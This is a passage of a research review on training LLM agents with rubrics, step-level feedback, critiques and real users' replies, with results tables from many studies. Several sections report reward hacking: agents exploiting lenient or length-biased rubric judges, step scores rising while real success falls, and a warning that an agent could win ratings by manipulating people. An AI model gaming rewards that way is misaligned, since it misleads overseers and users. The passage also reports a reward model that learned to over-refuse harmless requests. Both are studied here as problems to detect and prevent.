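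A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than a separate rubric for each task. AutoLibra also applies one list to every task, but its criteria come from faults that people saw in the type of agent being evaluated.

Gunjal and colleagues tested written answers, not agents. In *AdaRubric*, Ding (2026) had a model write rubrics for agents from the task description alone. Scores based on these rubrics correlated with human ratings at 0.79, and training on them raised task success by 6.8% to 8.5% over the best alternative. Of AutoLibra's competitors, this method takes the least human effort, because no one has to comment on anything. Zhu and colleagues did not compare AutoLibra's metrics with ones that a model had written without comments, so their results can't show how much the human comments added.

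### Rubrics from experts' explanations

Two studies from 2026 start from experts' remarks, as AutoLibra does. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses the comments that reviewers leave in the margins of a document. A model drafts a rubric from these comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer would write about other passages. When a prediction is wrong, the model revises the criterion responsible. This resembles AutoLibra's coverage test, except that every mismatch leads to a specific correction.

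Averaged over nine tasks, the predictions scored 2.9 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.7 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.9 after ten rounds of revision. They scored 4.0 when the model saw three similar past comments instead of a rubric. However, people had written the comments for only two of the tasks, reviews of research proposals and of essays, and these scored just 0.4 and 0.7 points higher with the final rubric than without a rubric. For the other seven, a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, and the average gain was 2.4 points, presumably because a rubric is much easier to recover from comments that were based on one.

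*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the Baba-Is-AI experiment lacked. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite questions for a search engine. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained why some worked better than others. The researchers condensed these explanations into four weighted criteria: preserving the meaning, preserving important names and numbers, being specific, and being well-formed. They then trained the model with different rewards, keeping everything else the same.

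| Reward | Groups of eight with differing rewards | Answer among the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Success or failure | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Designed metric for search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Designed metric plus the experts' rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

With the success-or-failure reward, GRPO learned nothing from over 90% of groups, and the rewritten questions did worse than the originals. The designed metric gave partial credit for how many useful results appeared and how high they ranked. This fixed the learning problem, but the rewritten questions only matched the originals. Adding the rubric gained another two points. Two outside judges that had not seen the rubric also rated the final answers slightly higher, so the model does not seem to have learned only what its own judge rewards.

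This is good evidence that a hundred grades with explanations can improve on both an outcome reward and a designed metric, though only for one small model and one set of general-knowledge questions. The four criteria are fairly obvious, so a language model might have proposed something similar without any experts, a possibility Bansal and colleagues did not test.

### Over-optimising a rubric

An agent can over-optimise against a judge that follows a rubric, as it can against any other judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias towards long or flattering answers among the weaknesses that an agent can exploit.

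Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a training judge wrongly marks criteria as met in answers to medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly accepted and calculated what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

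The second problem is that the rubric itself leaves things out, and a better judge doesn't solve this. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the better judge to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this imbalance is the cause, though they haven't tested it by changing the weights.

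People's comments might be a useful source of criteria about what to avoid, because many of them are complaints about faults that actually happened, such as "Don't click it again." When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about pitfalls from their model-written rubrics, the results did not change. They suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes will matter. Nobody seems to have tested whether pitfalls taken from real comments work better.

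Researchers have also proposed remedies that need no extra comments. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at every step, so the rubric keeps changing during training. It also regularly compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. A widening gap is a warning sign, though a constant one may only mean that one judge is more lenient. Where a reliable outcome reward exists, developers can keep it alongside the rubric. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

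As a safeguard, AutoLibra collects new comments as the agent changes. In Baba-Is-AI, five of the nine metrics appeared only after the first round, when the agent had stopped wandering at random and begun to make more interesting mistakes. With the new metrics, coverage rose from 65% to 92%. But the old metrics stayed on the list with the same definitions, so an agent that had learned to exploit one could keep doing so.

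## Comparisons of feedback on steps with rewards for outcomes

AutoLibra's metrics grade whole attempts, as most rubrics do, so an agent that trains on them still has to work out which of its actions to change. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as attempts get longer. The most direct remedy is feedback on single steps.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to order a laptop for a colleague. At step 7 it picks her old office from a list of 30 addresses. It does everything else correctly, but the laptop goes to the wrong city.

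With an outcome reward, the agent gets a single 0, which counts equally against all 20 actions. The agent can learn that step 7 caused the failure only by comparing many attempts, some of which must have the right address.

The 20 step labels mark only step 7 as wrong, but they don't tell the agent which of the other 29 addresses is right. If the agent already knows that exactly one step was wrong, the labels only identify that step, which gives the agent just log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information.

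A single sentence of feedback can identify the mistaken step and show how to correct it, as in "At step 7 you chose the Leeds office, but she moved to Bristol in May." The agent could then get this order right on its next attempt. A more general instruction, such as "Look up the current office in the staff directory before you choose an address", would help with other people's orders too. But the agent has to understand the feedback, and false feedback could lead it to send the next laptop to the wrong city.

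A person's comment on an agent's step differs from an outcome reward in that it is about a single step and is in words. Many experiments change both at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

### Step labels in maths

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison for language models. It used GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. One version of the model learned from rewards for correct final answers, and another learned by imitating full solutions that people had written, so it had supervision on every step. Annotators then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind correct answers.

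| Training | How the model chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
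| Imitation of human solutions | step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers and training on steps produced similar numbers of wrong answers, although the first needed only a few tokens of human input per problem and the second needed hundreds. The models differed in their reasoning. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got full marks because its final answer was correct.

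Human solutions are demonstrations, so most of the table doesn't test feedback on the model's own steps. To provide such feedback, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. A reward model trained on these labels was only slightly better at choosing solutions than one trained on final answers. The difference in the rate of faulty reasoning, 3.5% against 4.4%, is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

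The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where bad steps rarely lead to the right answer. An agent that serves people, for example, could get high satisfaction ratings by manipulating them, and rewarding the outcome would encourage this.

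*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. To make the labels more useful, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that the latest reward model had rated highly. In a smaller test, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this method.

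The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Its score for a solution with n steps is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a solution has 20 steps and each has a probability of 0.98, the score is about 0.67. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.07, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues used the step-level model's scores to pick the best of many solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The picks were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, they were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

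Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with smaller models. In place of human labellers, they used the large step-level model to label the same solutions in two ways, step by step up to the first mistake and with one verdict for the whole solution. The only extra information in the step labels was the position of the first mistake. The reward models trained on step labels chose better solutions at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

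The test may also explain the earlier tie. A small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Step labels worked better when both kinds were plentiful.

### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained one of the most influential reasoning models without step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model, lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and their correctness is hard to determine because models don't label them reliably enough and people can't label enough of them. The model in training also learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek found step scores useful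 for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

Training rewarded R1-Zero, the first version of the model, only for correct answers and correct formatting. Its success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or more than five million in total. Over that many attempts, errors in credit assignment can average out.

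This is good evidence that outcome rewards can be enough, but weaker evidence against step feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no results for the step-level attempts and cautions that they don't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models that judge only the final answer to reasoning problems, so it mainly objected to learned judges in general. Few agent developers can run five million attempts, since an agent has to wait for a website or another program to respond after every action.

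### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent's work is easier to divide into steps, because each action is a step, but those steps are harder to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a single action, unlike a line of algebra, is often not clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, did this without human labels. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It attempts each task several times, and a program records every situation s and action a. The value of an action is then the average result of the attempts that included it:

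Q(s, a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here n is the number of attempts in which the agent took action a in situation s, and each r is the final reward from one of those attempts, reduced slightly for delay. If the agent picks the old office in ten attempts and all fail, Q is 0. If it picks the new one in ten others and six succeed, Q is 0.6. A reward model learns to predict these values, including for actions that weren't in its training data, and the agent trains on those predictions. The process then repeats with the improved agent.

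After three rounds of 10,000 attempts, a small Llama model's success rate on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, reached 76.1% without this training. But Choudhury didn't train another copy of the agent directly on the final rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much the step scores contributed. The step scores also contain only information from the outcomes, organised by action.

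Step scores can also come from demonstrations. In another experiment, the reward model learned to distinguish an expert agent's actions from the learner's. One round of training on its scores raised the success rate to 82.8%, compared with 73.9% after one round with scores derived from outcomes. Imitating the same demonstrations alone gave 63.4%.

A step score can only rank actions the agent has already thought of trying. Choudhury added a few lines to the prompt during training, asking the agent to hypothesize where the object might be and to explore different strategies. With the same reward model, the first round then reached 84% instead of 73.9%. Agents therefore need more than good credit assignment, and advice about what else to try may help.

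### An early model of helpful steps

*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to read an agent's attempts 20 steps at a time and list the steps that had helped. A much smaller model learned to make the same judgement, and the agent then trained to imitate those of its own steps that this model judged helpful.

The method raised the success rate of a baseline agent trained on demonstrations from 62.6% to 64.1% in ALFWorld, from 45.8% to 47.1% in a game of science experiments and from 57.5% to 59.7% in street navigation. Gains were larger, at 3.5 to 12 points, when the agent also practised in the test environments and the small model picked out its helpful steps there. Asking GPT-4 to supply the actions themselves, with the same limit on how much it could write, made the agent worse on two of the three tasks, which suggests that GPT-4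 could recognise a useful action more easily than it could choose one.

Despite the name "language feedback model", the agent learned only from a yes or no for each step. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version of the small model that explained its judgements, but its yes-or-no labels matched GPT-4's slightly less often. The explanations could help people check the labels, but the researchers didn't test whether the explanations could help the agent. No agent in the study learned from outcome rewards.

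### Critics that explain what is wrong with an action

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, went further and let the agent use the explanation. One language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each:

1. As the agent, it proposes an action.
2. As the critic, it predicts in a short summary how the rest of the attempt will go, and uses the prediction to explain why the action is good or bad.
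3. As the reviser, it reads the critique and proposes a better action.
4. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the revised action without a critique.

This works only if the critic's predictions become realistic. After each action, the model combines what happened next with its prediction of what will follow. Training then makes the earlier prediction more like this combined account. The critic can therefore learn from single steps, before an attempt ends. Researchers have long trained numerical critics the same way.

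The main test was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service requests by talking to a simulated user and changing a database. Hong and colleagues also used Twenty Questions and a set of hard maths problems. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, trained on outcome rewards for the same number of updates. The table gives success rates. In the "critiques as rankings" column, the model samples several actions and trains on the one with the best critique, without revising anything.

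| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | Critiques as rankings | Critiques for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, shop | 31% | 32% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 14% | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Twenty Questions | 17.2% | 18.4% | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 52.3% | 52.5% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| QwQ-32B, shop | 52% | 49% | 51% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B, airline | 41% | 39% | 36% | 43% |
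| QwQ-32B, Twenty Questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| QwQ-32B, maths | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

Hong and colleagues describe this as a 30% improvement over standard reinforcement learning on the shop tasks and Twenty Questions. On the shop tasks, only the smaller model improved that much. The larger one reached 56%, compared with 52% under PPO, an improvement of about 8%. The method also worked about as well when half of each batch came from old attempts, which PPO and GRPO can't easily reuse, so it needed half as many new attempts.

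### A diagnosis for every turn

A critic can find a mistake more easily after seeing the outcome than before, when it has to predict what will happen. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this hindsight to adapt the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues to agents. In its method, HINT, the agent makes a single attempt. The agent's own model then reads the whole attempt and its outcome, and writes a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a corrected action. A teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the model, rereads each turn together with its diagnosis, and training moves the agent's probability for every token towards the teacher's.

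The diagnosis compresses what the model learned from the rest of the attempt. To judge step 7 of the laptop order, the teacher would read that the address was out of date, but it wouldn't see steps 8 to 20. Liu and colleagues tested several alternatives with Qwen3-4B on τ-bench and on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Training | τ-bench, shop | τ-bench, airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
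| GRPO with outcome rewards, eight attempts per task | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| Teacher sees a complete successful attempt | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher sees only the outcome | 28.2% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
| Teacher sees only the response to the action | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Teacher sees only the diagnosis | 33.9% | 18.5% | 63.1% |
| HINT: diagnosis, response and outcome | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
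| Diagnosis converted to one reward per turn | 31.4% | 17.5% | 60.1% |

HINT beat GRPO by less than two points on τ-bench, and by 2 to 4 points with a larger model. Its main advantage was efficiency, as it used one attempt per task instead of eight and about half the computing time. Both methods went through the training tasks only once, so more training might have let GRPO catch up.

The worst results came from the teacher with the most detailed information, a complete successful attempt. Training with this teacher left the agent worse than it had been before. Liu and colleagues think the teacher rewarded the agent for copying the demonstration, whether or not the copied action suited the agent's situation. For example, if the demonstration reached the order form through a search box, the teacher might mark down an agent that sensibly used the menu.

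Error messages have the opposite weakness of being too narrow. In one attempt, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then searched the database for that name and got the response "user not found". A teacher that saw only this response tried to correct the name, but when given a diagnosis, it corrected the decision to search at all. Across all turns in which the agent used the wrong tool, the share of the correction directed at the choice of tool rose from 2.2% without a diagnosis to 37.6% with one.

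### Separating steps from words

Feedback can combine the two properties in four ways:

| | On the whole attempt | On each step |
|---|---|---|
| Number | outcome reward | step labels |
| Words | one comment on the result | a comment on each action |

None of these studies tests all four with the same agent, tasks and source of feedback, as a clean experiment would, but several change only one property.

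The controlled test by Lightman and colleagues is the best evidence that feedback on steps helps even without words. Their two sets of labels differed only in whether they gave the position of the first mistake. The result agrees with the theory, in which knowing the position of an error greatly shortened the search for a hidden solution. But the test measured how well a reward model picks solutions, not how well an agent learns.

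*FaithMed* (2026) trained small models to answer medical questions and rewarded them for good use of evidence, either at each step or once for the whole answer. Rewarding each step raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points over the starting model. A single reward for use of evidence across the whole answer helped some models but did little for others or made them slightly worse.

Smaller units aren't always better, because comparisons between single steps are more precise but also noisier than comparisons between whole attempts, as *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Its method mixes the two for each action, weighting them by how improbable the agent's response was. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. It uses only outcome rewards and adds almost no computation, so it is a stronger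 baseline for natural-language feedback than plain GRPO.

The most useful comparison for verbal feedback is between the last two columns of the table from Hong and colleagues, where a critic commented in words on each action. When training used the critiques only to rank actions, the smaller model reached 29% on the shop tasks, no better than PPO. When the model could read the critique and change its action, it reached 42%. This suggests that the directive part of the critique produced the gain on these tasks. The larger model gained 5 points on the shop tasks and 7 on the airline tasks, but the differences on Twenty Questions were at most 2 points.

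On the shop tasks, a numerical critic predicted success better than the written critic trained on the same attempts. Hong and colleagues converted the written critiques into probabilities and found that these explained 33% of the variation in results, compared with 41% for the numerical critic. The written critiques must therefore have been useful for some reason other than accuracy. They didn't train an agent with the numerical critic, which would have been the most direct comparison.

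Liu and colleagues also tested a version of HINT that reduced each diagnosis to one reward per turn. Success fell by 2 to 9 points, to slightly below GRPO's level. The agent never reads the diagnoses in either version and learns only from numbers derived from them. In HINT, these are the teacher's probabilities for every token, which show where in the turn the error lies and what to write instead. The comparison shows that one number per turn loses much of what the diagnosis contained, although each of these alternatives ran only once, while HINT ran three times.

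Single-step tasks provide a rough test of whether verbal feedback helps when it doesn't address separate actions. In maths, where the agent takes only one action, the method of Hong and colleagues beat GRPO by 3.7 points with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger, but fell slightly behind PPO with the larger. Its lead on the shop customer-service tasks was 10 and 7 points. Critiques may therefore be most valuable when tasks involve many actions, although maths and customer service also differ in other ways. In tests by Song and colleagues, full critiques beat bare verdicts on single answers, so verbal feedback can help even without separate steps.

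Hübotter and colleagues came closest to measuring the effects of richer feedback and finer credit assignment in one experiment, the programming test in which each contributed. Nobody seems to have repeated it with a long agent task.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic to write advice that leads to success. It states that its experiments don't establish that language is generally better than numerical scores, because a fair comparison would need the same computing budget and the same way of using the feedback. It also warns that on self-contained problems such as maths, a critic rewarded for the agent's success can learn to write out the solution.

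People labelled the steps in the two founding maths studies, but models or software supplied all the feedback in the agent studies. In the study of spoken robot corrections, operators commented on single steps, but no robot learned from outcome rewards. So there is still no direct evidence that an agent learns more from a person's comments on its steps than from a reliable score for the result.

### Step rewards that are wrong or that agents exploit

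Choudhury observed the problem that DeepSeek had warned about. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while its step scores kept rising. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all their scores rose together. Only the true success rate revealed it, so developers using step rewards still need some reliable measure of outcomes.

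Retraining the reward model on the agent's latest attempts allowed further progress. Adding information from an older agent with a 65% success rate also helped. Without it, noisy step scores made the new agent's success rate fall from 64% to 32% before it recovered. When the scores also accounted for whether each action improved on the older agent's chances of success, training was stable and the success rate reached 82%.

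*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step reward models did badly on problems harder than those in their training data, and that ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step did better.

*VeriGate* (2026) keeps the step scores but has a separate verifier control them, so that a high score alone isn't enough. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each step with a program instead of a learned judge, based on the types of input and output the step should have. Flattery doesn't affect such a check, and no one has to label anything. But the check covers only what a program can test. For the laptop order, it could confirm that step 7 produced a valid company address, but the old office's address would also pass.

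A developer might also get step judgements from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judge only for correctly predicting whether a solution is right. Judges that check each step while reasoning make better predictions, so training reinforces step-checking without any step labels. The method deliberately produces an effect that Uesato and colleagues had found by accident. Both depend on bad steps leading to bad results, which isn't the case when an agent reaches its goal by breaking a rule.

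Written diagnoses are often wrong too. One of HINT's developers checked 75 of them and found 59% correct, 9% partly correct, 17% incorrect and 15% useless. HINT still improved the agent, partly because each diagnosis affects only how the teacher reads one turn. When the researchers instead trained the agent to imitate the corrected actions, including the wrong ones, success on the shop tasks fell from 34.9% to 29.1%.

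Some of the errors were systematic, as the model tended to attribute a failure to the latest turn instead of the earlier decision that had caused it. In the laptop order, it would identify the final click at step 20 as the mistake, rather than the address. More diagnoses from the same model wouldn't cancel out this bias, but a person who knows where the colleague works could correct the error with one remark.

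## Evidence from users of deployed systems

People who use AI at work already make remarks like that one. They point out mistakes, repeat requests and ask for changes because they want a better result, so the feedback takes no extra work from them. But developers have to find it among other messages, and users don't write with training in mind. Most of the public evidence comes from logs of chatbot conversations, not from agents that take many actions.

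### How much feedback there is

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models by people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations and found feedback in 92% of those messages in WildChat and 72% in LMSYS.

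*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less feedback. It used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages, also from WildChat. The model classed 17% as negative feedback, 1% as positive and 82% as neither.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, so "Could you label the y-axis?" would qualify. Peng and colleagues looked for explicit opinions. The LMSYS conversations were also limited to ones where earlier researchers had found feedback, so 72% is too high an estimate for ordinary conversations.

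Finding the feedback automatically can be hard. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o mini, it missed 64% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models probably do better. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model, and found few errors in a sample of its positive and negative labels.

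Genuine feedback may also apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback in a set of real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a person who checked 165 of its classifications marked 86% as correct. If this share also held for the 17% from WildChat, then as a very rough estimate, about 8% of follow-up messages would contain a complaint that could improve the model for everyone.

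The rest of the feedback could still help a model adapt to the person who wrote it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes one way to do this, with a reward model that takes the user's earlier conversations into account.

### Training on users' complaints

To test whether the content of complaints is useful, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write new answers to requests where the user had criticised the original answer. It wrote one version after reading the criticism and another after seeing only the request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 of these conversations. The table shows the results with WildChat data. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

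| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers where users had complained, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

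Using the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the hard ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. The pasta example shows how this could happen, since the training data would pair the original request with a vegan recipe and so teach the model to add a requirement the user hasn't mentioned.

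Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' complaints are useful and that the usual evaluations fail to show it. They used 1,000 real examples, keeping only complaints that seemed to apply to everyone, and asked two models to revise the criticised answers with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

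A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time if Gemini 3 Flash had written both revisions and 54% of the time if Qwen3-8B had. The judge tended to favour changes of style over corrections of content.

This could explain part of the earlier result, since a model also scored the answers there, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Liu and colleagues also compared the new answers directly, using a reward model. Answers that used the complaint won only 48% of the time, even when the reward model was given the complaint too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them. Their success rates also depend on a judge that often disagreed with human checkers on real conversations (Cohen's kappa was only 0.24, where 0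 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, in a second experiment, where the researchers planted known errors in good answers and had Gemini write the feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without feedback and 60% when told only that something was wrong. The rate rose to 66% when the feedback identified the problem and 81% when it explained how to fix it. A user's bare "that's wrong" therefore helps, but explaining the fix improved the rate by about three times as much.

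### A reward model from conversation logs

Peng and colleagues used real users' replies to train a reward model, WildReward. A language model sorted the replies into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, engagement with the answer, and explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded the neutral replies, which left about 186,000 examples scored from 1 to 4. The reward model learned to estimate the chance that a user's reaction to an answer would be above each level, and the answer's score is

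R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

where y is the level of the reaction. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

WildReward did about as well as reward models trained on preference pairs from paid annotators or other sources. The 8-billion-parameter version scored lower than seven of eight competitors on RewardBench, a common test. But it scored 69.7% on a test of whether a reward model rates correct answers above longer or better-formatted ones, while the best competitor scored 62.8%. This may be because users trying to get something done are less impressed by formatting than annotators are.

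Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train a Llama model, which raised its average on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%. Training with ArmoRM, an established reward model, raised it to 60.4% in the same set-up. For a fixed amount of data, replies from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, an advantage that a small team of annotators can't match.

However, a few misleading replies can do a lot of harm. When a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints, only about 0.3% of the data. This raised the share of test cases in which the smaller version of WildReward chose a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests that merely looked sensitive or needed a normal answer, the share of correct choices fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, because the reward model now chose refusals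 too often.

### Learning from the next message

Reducing a user's reply to a score discards any instructions in it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method, to conversations. The model recomputes the probability of each token in its answer with the user's next message added to the prompt, labelled as a message from the future, and learns from the changes.

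In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With the objection in its prompt, the model assigns a much lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages those words but not the "YES".

This method doesn't need a judge, a reward model or a way to pick out the messages that contain feedback. If the user asks for an email and then asks "What is 27*4?", the second message hardly changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The researchers showed this for a small set of examples, though in some of them an unrelated message slightly reinforced the previous answer, as if moving on were a mild sign of approval.

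For the main test, they trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations from *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues), which were chosen because the users had given feedback. They also trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
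| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and programming) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from real users' ordinary messages, and the method didn't seriously damage the model even with unfiltered data. Choosing conversations that contained feedback clearly helped. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and programming.

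The users were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models being trained. Imitating the GPT models' answers halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score, so the improvement can't have come from copying them. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't train a model on scores derived from the same users' replies, so the experiment doesn't show that the wording of those replies was more useful than a score.

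They also tested whether a model can adapt to one person, but used language models to simulate the users. With a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the untrained model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When they suddenly reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

### A score from every reply and a hint from some

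OpenClaw-RL, by Wang and colleagues, uses both the score and the wording. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using it:

1. The agent responds to a message, and the user replies.
2. A judge model reads the response and the reply, and scores the response +1, 0 or −1.
3. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes up to three short hints based on it.
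4. The agent's model rereads its response with one of the hints in its prompt, as in SDPO.
5. After every 16 examples, training updates the weights while the agent continues to work.

The training objective is a weighted sum:

L = w₁ L_score + w₂ L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. The first term comes from GRPO, but a real conversation has only one response to each message, so there is no group to compare it with, and the score itself serves as the advantage. The second term is absent when the reply contains no correction. For the model's four likeliest tokens at each point in the response, the hint gives an advantage of

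A = q × clip( log(p_hint / p), −1, 1 )

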